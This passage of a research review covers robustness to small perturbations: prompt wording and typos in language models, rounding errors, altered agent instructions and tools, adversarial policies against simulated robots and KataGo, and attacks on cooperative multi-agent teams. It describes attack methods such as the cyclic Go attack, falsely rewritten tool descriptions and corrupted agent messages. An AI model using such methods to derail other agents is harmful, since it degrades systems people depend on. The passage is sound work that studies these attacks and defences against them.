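Text has no natural counterpart to ε, since replacing one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it. Most tests of language models therefore use changes that should preserve the meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests of this kind. One study found that performance varied when only separators, capitalization and spacing changed. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 percent with the worst wording, 45.48 points below its score with the best. A study of 20 models on 39 tasks found that rewording an instruction could also change which model came out ahead.

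Results on multiple-choice questions seem especially fragile. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reordering the options alone changed accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of science questions.

Hua and colleagues argue, however, that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, or search its reply for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates and had another language model judge whether each answer was correct. With the judge's scoring, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across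 templates on the science questions fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is convincing evidence that rigid scoring exaggerated the effect on average accuracy. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, as in the robustness score discussed earlier. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27 percent of the questions, the answer was correct under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48 percent. The share of questions whose answers changed may be higher, because two different wrong answers count as the same result.

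An unexpected format can also cause harm. If a program extracts one agent's answer and passes it to another agent, it can miss a correct answer in the wrong format, just as a test with rigid format rules can.

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models with a wider range of changes. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each entry uses the most harmful change within its group.

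| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

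Larger Llama models clearly handle padding and added context better than smaller ones. Size helps much less with typing errors, which lower even the strongest models' scores by several points. A single change to the prompts also altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases. These figures are probably somewhat too high, since Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and picked the worst result in each group, which may partly reflect chance. They also asked the models for a single answer letter, so Hua and colleagues' objection may apply to part of the drop in scores.

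Messages between language model agents contain few typing errors, but their wording varies constantly, so the paraphrase column is the most relevant to interaction. Losses there are small for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues had a language model write the paraphrases, and they suspect that this made the questions easier by standardising the language. That would be a flaw in a test of how models handle human users, but model-written paraphrases are a fair imitation of what a neighbouring agent would write.

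Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that typing errors do so much damage because of how text is split into tokens. A language model receives tokens rather than letters, and a misspelt word usually splits into several unusual tokens, so changing one letter makes a much larger change to the network's input. Filler words such as "um" lengthen a prompt but consist of familiar tokens, and they had almost no effect on the four open models in the main test.

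When Zhu and colleagues put a typing error in one word out of ten, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With high reasoning effort, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, however, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per benchmark, so it is too early to conclude that reasoning makes models more fragile. Some of their typing errors may also have destroyed information, since failures on arithmetic problems mostly involved damaged numbers, which a reader often can't reconstruct from the rest of the text.

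In the weighted sum discussed earlier, random changes mostly cancel out. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) shows that they need not cancel in a language model. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on many randomly altered versions of the same prompts, and found that a large proportion of internal values shifted in a consistent direction. Such a shift moves the model towards or away from a decision boundary even if each alteration is random. Subtracting a suitable constant from the output scores restored some of the lost accuracy. The size of the problem is hard to judge from this study, because the researchers selected tasks on which the alterations had already lowered performance.

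### Rounding errors

A model's calculations can differ from run to run even when its input is the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Graphics processors don't always add in the same order, and different processors may round differently.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, investigated whether such tiny differences grow as they pass through a language model. They took the numbers that represent a prompt inside Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, shifted them by minute amounts and measured the change in the model's final internal state, from which it computes the scores for the next token. They distinguish three regimes by the size of the shift:

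- **Constant:** the shift is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** the shift survives, but rounding errors dominate the response. Its size is then almost the same in every direction, although the Jacobian predicts large differences.
- **Signal-dominated:** the shift is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the response again depends on direction roughly as the Jacobian predicts.

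Higher numerical precision moves the boundaries between these regimes towards smaller shifts but does not remove them.

To measure instability, Islam and colleagues increased the shift in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. The median ratio was 0 for both models on both sets of prompts because most steps left the output unchanged. A few steps caused sudden jumps, which raised the means to between 260,000 and 8.8 million.

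The means are large mainly because the steps are so small. A jump of 0.0001 across a step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a ratio of a million. The largest total change in the internal state was between 0.0001 and 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the average margin between the top two tokens stayed the same to four decimal places. These rounding errors would rarely change the next token on an ordinary prompt.

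Tiny perturbations can change a model's top token when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues created a near-tie by perturbing the prompt "The capital of France is" until its top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then tested a grid of about 40,000 tiny shifts in each of three planes. Between 15 and 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, in a speckled pattern with hundreds of separate regions. This percentage measures how irregular the boundary is around one artificial tie, not how often ordinary answers would change from one run to the next.

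Near-ties arise naturally, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. If rounding altered one token in every 10,000, a 100-token answer would change about 1 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 63 percent of the time, and everything after the altered token could differ too. This may partly explain why reruns on hosted models and on vLLM differ under supposedly identical conditions. Islam and colleagues measured only next-token prediction, not how often a complete answer changes or how often such a change matters.

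They also hypothesise that rounding errors cause a significant fraction of failures in systems of several agents, and in their discussion they treat such failures as explained. None of their experiments involved more than one model, and the cause of failures can't be inferred from a failure rate alone. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to run the same group of agents with and without reproducible arithmetic and compare the failures.

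### Agents with altered instructions, context and tools

A change to an agent's input can affect a long series of actions, not just one answer. Xu and colleagues measured this in AgentPerturb, the paired test described earlier. They removed needed information, added irrelevant information or replaced correct information with false information in the user's request, the written procedures, the tool descriptions or the context from earlier work. Changes to tools and context are especially relevant to interacting agents, which can write to a shared memory or supply one another with tools.

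Ten recent models attempted tasks from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents consists of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon consists of tasks that require many steps in ordinary software. Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8 percent, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4 percent.

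More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4.4 percent of its score, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores almost as high on a general capability index, lost 46.6 percent. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Hunyuan-3-High solved only four of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks, so its relative loss of 48 percent depends heavily on those four.

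The most harmful alteration also depended on the kind of work. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage. On APEX-Agents, the losses were spread more evenly, and altered procedures did the most harm. Many of these edits substantially change the meaning of the input, so the drops do not measure sensitivity to small changes. An agent that follows a false instruction may be responding as intended.

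However, the size of an edit did not predict its effect well. Xu and colleagues examined 67 changes to the tools of Hunyuan-3-High in more detail. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a real tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. One rewrite falsely described a file reader as able to open only certain types of file. Xu and colleagues suggest that such an edit does more harm because the tool still works and produces no error message. The comparison is rough because there were only about 20 cases of each kind.

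Altered inputs also made some successful runs use many more tokens. Hunyuan-3-High's average per successful run rose by 73 percent because a few runs became very long, but the median hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not raise the possibility that its input had been altered in any of the 30. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it into later reasoning and the final result. In a group of agents, that result could become part of another agent's input.

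## Experiments with trained policies in a shared environment

In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In competitive games, the opponents are usually policies from the same training run, often older copies. This is called self-play. These policies are useful for studying interaction because they receive another agent's position as numbers in their input, which an experimenter can alter or hide.

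The first attacks on trained policies edited the input directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that policies trained by three algorithms on four Atari games were all vulnerable to adversarial examples. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that crafted changes were about ten times as effective as random noise. But in a shared environment, an agent can normally influence another agent's input only through its own actions.

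### Opponents that win through the victim's observations

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent can make another agent's policy fail through its actions alone. They used two-player games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo Humans a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Each policy observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

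The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were existing policies trained through self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The researchers froze a victim's weights and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent had no access to the victim's weights or sensors.

In You Shall Not Pass, this adversarial blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it.

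To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical starting position, changing nothing else. The masked runner beat the same adversary in 99 percent of games. But masking also raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent.

This control works because a blocker can affect a runner both by physically obstructing it and by changing what it observes, and masking removes only the second effect. If the adversary had won by obstruction, a runner that couldn't see it should have lost at least as often. The adversary's advantage vanished instead, so it must have come through the runner's observation of its position. Masking also doesn't simply make the runner better, since the normal blocker did better against the masked runner.

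The attack worked less well in other games. In Sumo Humans a player that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but against the other two the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent, less than normal opponents did. It did much worse in a sumo game between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary controls only 15 of the victim's input numbers in that game, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans. But in the weighted-sum model, that difference would increase the advantage of aligned changes over random ones by a factor of only 1.3. The robots' bodies also differ between the two games, so the comparison is weak evidence about input size.

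Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent, but it made the runner worse at ordinary play, even when the training included normal opponents. A second adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first, but by lying down and tripping the runner rather than by confusing it.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

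KataGo, an open-source Go program, is too strong for its failures to be put down to poor play in general, which might explain the failures of the humanoid robots, since they were not especially skilled. In July 2026 South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, only split the first two games of a match against KataGo despite a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo combines a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

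In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind. A hard-coded rule against early passing completely stopped this attack.

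Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack, called the cyclic attack. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go better.

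People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time champion, described on a livestream how people now beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing foolish, chaotic moves, even after giving them nine stones. His account, in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), suggests the weakness persists, but it includes no win rates.

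In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to defend against the attack by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table shows how often each program lost to adversaries trained or retrained against it.

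| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
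| New program | A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search usually helps the defending program. The adversary that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, beating the same version in 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.

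In the nine-round defence, each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95 percent of the time. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker with less than 5 percent of the computation spent on the final defender. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The program had learned to handle the attacks it saw without learning the general idea behind them. Successive attacks differed in details that make little difference to a human defender, such as the size of the small group inside the ring.

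The new program in the last row was used to test one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge rings that span a large area. Tseng and colleagues instead used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it was also vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack, this lowered the measured probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. However, the other defences also did well against old attacks and failed against new ones.

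Self-play may also be a cause, since a program that only plays versions of itself may never see such strategies. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in the fighting game Street Fighter. Population methods mostly produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained only against the computer, but every policy eventually lost more than half the time to an opponent trained to beat it.

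### Small changes or unfamiliar situations?

A blocker on the ground has very different joint positions from one on its feet, and a ring can involve dozens of stones, so neither is a small perturbation in any of the usual norms. Gleave and colleagues also set no limit on how far the adversary could depart from normal behaviour. Their results therefore show that one agent's behaviour can disrupt another's network, but they don't show that a small change in behaviour is enough to do so.

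The unfamiliarity of the victim's inputs seems to explain part of the effect. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the internal values of a victim's network during normal play, and the values during games against the adversary were the least likely under that model. This fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account, in which networks fail on inputs that lie off the surface occupied by their training data.

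But unfamiliarity alone was usually harmless. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp were also unlike anything in training, and they won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though up to half in Kick and Defend. As with images, harmful inputs were rare and took a search to find. This is mildly reassuring about agents that behave oddly without trying to cause harm.

The Go failures look more like too little sensitivity than too much. In a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it, even though the board has been changing in an important way for many moves. A smoother network would not fix that and might be worse.

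Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment on Go by Lan and others that comes closer to testing a small change in input. Adding two carefully chosen moves to a position made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 search visits, although a longer search rated the position about the same as before. This is input sensitivity in the strict sense, but Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions were unrealistic, because the move history implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

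An experimenter could connect the two kinds of evidence by limiting how far the adversary may depart from a normal opponent's actions, then gradually raising the limit. If the victim began to fail at a very low limit, the cause would be sensitivity to small changes.

### Perturbed observations and messages in cooperative teams

Experiments on cooperative teams use small perturbations, but the experimenter edits the observations directly. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked one member of a team in the battle game StarCraft II. They trained an attacker to find which actions by that agent would most reduce the team's reward, then computed perturbations of the agent's observations that made it take those actions. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9 percent to zero.

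This result supplies a step missing from Darius and colleagues' argument, since changing one network's input made the whole system perform worse. But it doesn't separate how easily the perturbation changes one agent's actions from how much damage those actions do. The damage can be large even when no network is sensitive to its input. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaced one team member with a "traitor" trained to make the team lose, and this alone caused heavy defeats.

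In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), teams trained to cope with wrong actions by their members were also robust to perturbed observations, which they had never encountered in training. Teams trained with a rival method on perturbed observations were not robust to wrong actions. A perturbed observation can only harm the team through the action it produces, so teammates that compensate for bad actions protect against both. In feedback terms, such a team attenuates the disturbance even if its individual members are sensitive.

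Later attacks need less knowledge of the team. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still trains an attacker, which targets the most critical agents and changes no input by more than 0.1. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker that can see only the agents' observations, or nothing at all. The perturbations prevent the agents from cooperating by making their views of the environment disagree. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou report that this was effective across 22 environments. A badly calibrated sensor could also cause such disagreement, though it would probably do less damage than a deliberate attack.

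*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) limits how many messages an attacker can corrupt but allows any change to those messages, because norms measure changes to messages as poorly as changes to other text. This suits interaction well, since a single neighbour can change only its own message, but can change it in any way.

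Their defence trains a policy that acts on a few randomly chosen messages. In use, the agent computes an action for every subset of that size and takes the most common one, or the median if actions are continuous. Suppose an agent receives five messages, which form ten pairs, and uses them in pairs. A corrupted message appears in only four of these, so if the six clean pairs all lead to the same action, it can't change the outcome. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for this scheme and report much higher rewards under attack than with other defences. But the scheme relies on the honest messages overlapping in content. If only one agent has seen an obstacle, its warning may be outvoted too.

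### Training that penalises sensitivity

Another approach is to make the policies themselves less sensitive. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, add a penalty to the training objective of each agent. For a policy π and an observation o, the penalty is

R(o) = max D(π(o + δ), π(o)), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where D measures the difference between two outputs, such as two sets of action probabilities. Training then minimises

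L + λ × (the sum of the agents' average penalties)

where L is the usual objective, which is lower when the policy earns more reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each update, the program searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, in a few steps like those of PGD, and adjusts the weights to reduce that change. This can make training unstable, because the worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights do. Their method, ERNIE, therefore takes that shift into account when it computes each update.

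A theorem supports the idea. Suppose the policy's action probabilities, with their changes added up, have a Lipschitz constant of K, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If every observation is off by at most ε, the policy's expected total reward changes by at most

2Kε/(1 − γ)²

The bound grows quickly as future rewards get more weight. With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 200, which is uninformative because the total always lies between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, Kε would have to be at most 0.0005. The theorem shows why smoothness should help, but it gives a useful guarantee only for very smooth policies, very small errors or short horizons.

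Bukharin and colleagues trained four agents to control traffic lights on a small grid, then changed the cars' speed, the traffic flow or the road layout, or added noise to the observations. Small changes noticeably reduced the reward of ordinary policies, while the reward of policies trained with ERNIE was more stable. Training with random noise helped against noise but not against changed car speeds. The best training runs were equally good with and without ERNIE's penalty, so the gain came from avoiding bad runs. In small particle games, including cooperative navigation, ERNIE matched or outperformed the standard method at every noise level.

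Wider networks were also more robust. When the researchers tuned networks of different widths to perform similarly under light perturbation, those with 32 or 64 hidden units did much worse under stronger perturbation than those with 128 or 256. This agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's argument that smoothness requires extra parameters.

A second version of the method penalises changes in the team's estimated future reward when one or a few agents switch to a different action. In the traffic task, Bukharin and colleagues adversarially altered a randomly chosen agent's action 3 or 5 percent of the time, and the policies trained with this penalty kept a higher reward than the others. Of these tests, this one is closest to the case where one agent's behaviour disturbs the rest, although the alterations were deliberately harmful.

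*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) trains agents against the worst nearby actions of other agents. An earlier method estimated the worst case with a single gradient step, which can miss it. ROMAX instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the reward estimated by a neural network. The bound may not hold for the actual reward if that estimate is wrong.

A penalty on sensitivity can hurt performance when a sharp response is correct. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments aren't always smooth and propose varying λ with the situation. The penalty also covers only perturbations up to ε around observations that occur in training, so it offers no particular protection against an opponent whose behavior, such as lying down, produces observations outside that range.

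Newer work builds on both techniques. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing for agents that must find routes around one another. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains teams against attacks on the interaction between agents and uses ERNIE as one of its baselines.

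## Experiments with language model agents that exchange messages

Paraphrasing alone only slightly reduced the accuracy of most single language models in the tests described earlier. It could have a larger effect in a group, where each model responds to text written by other models. Several experiments from 2026 test this.

### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each model also received a short persona describing a player that maximises its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and adapts. The researchers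 wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran 30 games in each condition.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when both had the prose persona, and 23.0 percent of the time when both had the list. Their average payoff was 1.48 points per round lower with the list. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop in cooperation is 62 percentage points.

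To see how much of this depends on interaction, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Let Δ be the change in a model's cooperation rate when the persona changes. The paper defines three quantities:

S_fixed = the average of |Δ| over the four fixed opponents

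S_LLM = |Δ| when two copies of the model play each other

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

A positive gap A counts as amplification and a negative gap as attenuation. The table shows the results for two persona changes, on a scale where 1 means a change of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Prose to list: S_fixed | S_LLM | Gap A | Prose to table: S_fixed | S_LLM | Gap A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.481 | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
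| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.462 | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | 0.287 | 0.074 | 0.360 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.022 |

The paper's headline result concerns the change from prose to a list, whose effect mutual play amplified in three of the four models. For GPT-5.2, however, mutual play removed nearly all of the effect of changing from prose to a table. That change shifted the model's cooperation by 59 points on average against fixed opponents, but two copies that both had the table cooperated 97 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as two copies with the prose.

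Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and the way the prompt presented past rounds. That makes twelve comparisons for each of four models, or 48 in total. Judging by their confidence intervals, mutual play amplified the effect in 9 cases, attenuated it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. This tally is rough, because the comparisons overlap and the intervals are not adjusted for multiple testing, but it does not support the idea that interaction generally amplifies small changes. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of simulated societies, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) also allow for both outcomes: flaws in individual models may grow in a population, or the agents may converge on an average persona.

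### What the gap includes

The personas in the paper's appendix are not quite equivalent. In the prose version, the player should gain an advantage "while staying competitive". The list version has a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", which could push a model slightly more towards rivalry. This difference can't explain the result for GPT-5.2, because the table version contains the same phrase and hardly reduced cooperation between copies. It might explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the list and the table both lowered cooperation by about 36 points.

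A bigger problem is that both players received the changed persona. The paper describes the two agents as having matched configurations, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier position paper by the same researchers, states that both use the same persona format. Against a fixed opponent, only one player's persona changes. Part of the measured amplification therefore comes from altering two agents instead of one.

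A simple linear model roughly shows how much this could matter. Suppose the new persona lowers an agent's cooperation by d, and each agent lowers its cooperation by a further g for every unit its partner's falls. If both personas change, each agent's cooperation falls by x = d + gx, so x = d/(1 − g). If only one changes, that agent's cooperation falls by d/(1 − g²). GPT-5.2's figures of d = 0.271 and x = 0.752 give g = 0.64. Changing one persona would then lower that agent's cooperation by 0.46 instead of 0.75, and the gap between this fall and d would shrink from 0.48 to 0.19. Real cooperation rates aren't linear, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that interaction could account for some amplification even though the published gap overstates it.

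The prompts also differ in how they describe the opponent. Against a fixed opponent, the prompt states that the opponent follows a fixed policy, while in mutual play it states that the other agent is also a model with the same prompt framing. Being told that the opponent is a similar model may change a model's moves from the first round, before it has seen any of the opponent's moves. Some of the gap could therefore come from this description rather than from the exchange of moves.

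A cleaner experiment would keep the prompt the same, change only one player's persona and measure the effect on the other player's cooperation. This would also be closer to the risk that Darius and colleagues describe.

### The same kind of change in a network of 100 agents

Ye and colleagues' second experiment simulates a social network of 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, active agents see recent posts by their direct neighbours and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers wrote all the agents' profiles either as bullet points, with the opinion given as a number from −2 to 2 and a key explaining the scale, or as prose, with the opinion stated in words.

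GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action under both formats in 99.7 percent of matched decisions, but the same target for a reply or repost in only 55.1 percent. Under the prose format, the share of replies and reposts that went to agents with a different opinion was 5.15 percentage points higher, and the network's stance assortativity was 0.194 lower by round 15. Stance assortativity is 1 if agents interact only with those who share their opinion and 0 if opinion makes no difference.

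Results differed for other models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, interactions across opinions rose by 2.31 points and assortativity fell by only 0.035. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest change in targeting, with interactions across opinions falling by 7.35 points. Its change in assortativity was not statistically significant, but a second measure, the share of interactions within opinion groups, rose by 7.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed very little on any of the three measures.

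The researchers state that these results do not establish a causal path from the agents' choices of target to the structure of the network. They compute assortativity from the same replies and reposts that make up the targeting measure, and every agent received the new format. The network could therefore differ because 100 agents each changed individually, with no amplification between them. The 55.1 percent figure is also hard to interpret because it is not compared with repeated runs that use the same format. The average shifts in targeting and assortativity are more reliable because they rest on 30 pairs of runs.

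### A recorded partner in place of a live one

When an agent behaves differently while exchanging messages with another agent, the cause may be the text it receives or feedback, in which its own replies change what the partner sends next. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, used recorded messages to investigate these two possibilities. They ran two copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 200 rounds. Each copy's prompt contained some of its own earlier output. In a one-way link, one copy also received up to three recent messages from the other, which did not receive its replies. In a two-way link, each copy received messages from the other.

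A program sorted the outputs into three classes: failed generation, a class called D, and everything else. Li and colleagues use D only to compare conditions and do not interpret its absolute frequency. Their results therefore show that behaviour changed, but not whether it got better or worse.

At the lower of two randomness settings, each copy produced D in about 4 percent of rounds when it ran alone. With a one-way link, the sender stayed at that rate, while the receiver rose to about 25 percent. When the link was reversed, the other copy changed instead. With a two-way link, both copies produced D at a similarly high rate.

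The researchers then replaced the live sender with a recording from a third copy, which had run separately with its own random seed. The receiver's share of D exceeded the sender's by 0.207 with the live sender and by 0.221 with the recording. When the researchers instead gave the receiver more of its own earlier text, the difference was only 0.029. The change therefore required text from outside the receiver's own history, but that text did not have to come from a live partner.

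This shows that new input alone is enough to change behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effect of feedback, because the sender in a one-way link ignores the receiver and so already works like a recording. To test feedback, an experimenter could record one side of a two-way conversation, play it to a fresh copy of the other agent and compare the outcome with the live conversation. The two-way results hint that this test would find little effect of feedback on D, since listening to a partner produced about as much D whether or not the partner also listened.

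The change in input was also large, from no messages to several. A separate demonstration used a subtler change, giving GPT-2 the same five scripted questions in two different orders. In the original order, the model mostly repeated whatever the question suggested. When the last question came first, the model answered it sensibly, then answered each of the other four with a single "Yes" followed by a string of "No". The answers changed markedly with the order, but this is only one example, and the questions did not depend on the model's answers.

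GPT-2 is a poor guide to how often current models would behave like this. It has about one sixtieth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, itself a small model by current standards, and it was never trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues argue that it resembles the light models that run on phones, but those are normally trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 also performed very poorly in the main experiment. At the lower randomness setting, the receiver's share of failed rounds was 60 percentage points below the sender's, so the undisturbed sender must have failed in at least 60 percent of its rounds. Incoming messages may simply have helped the receiver recover from a kind of failure that current models would rarely have. The method would still work with any model, and replaying a recorded partner is an easy way to test whether a live one adds anything.

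### How fast near-identical committees diverge

Ye and colleagues compare average outcomes, while *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) measures how a small difference develops over time. In its experiments, committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios each had three options and covered subjects such as health, immigration and climate. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated its preferences as numbers.

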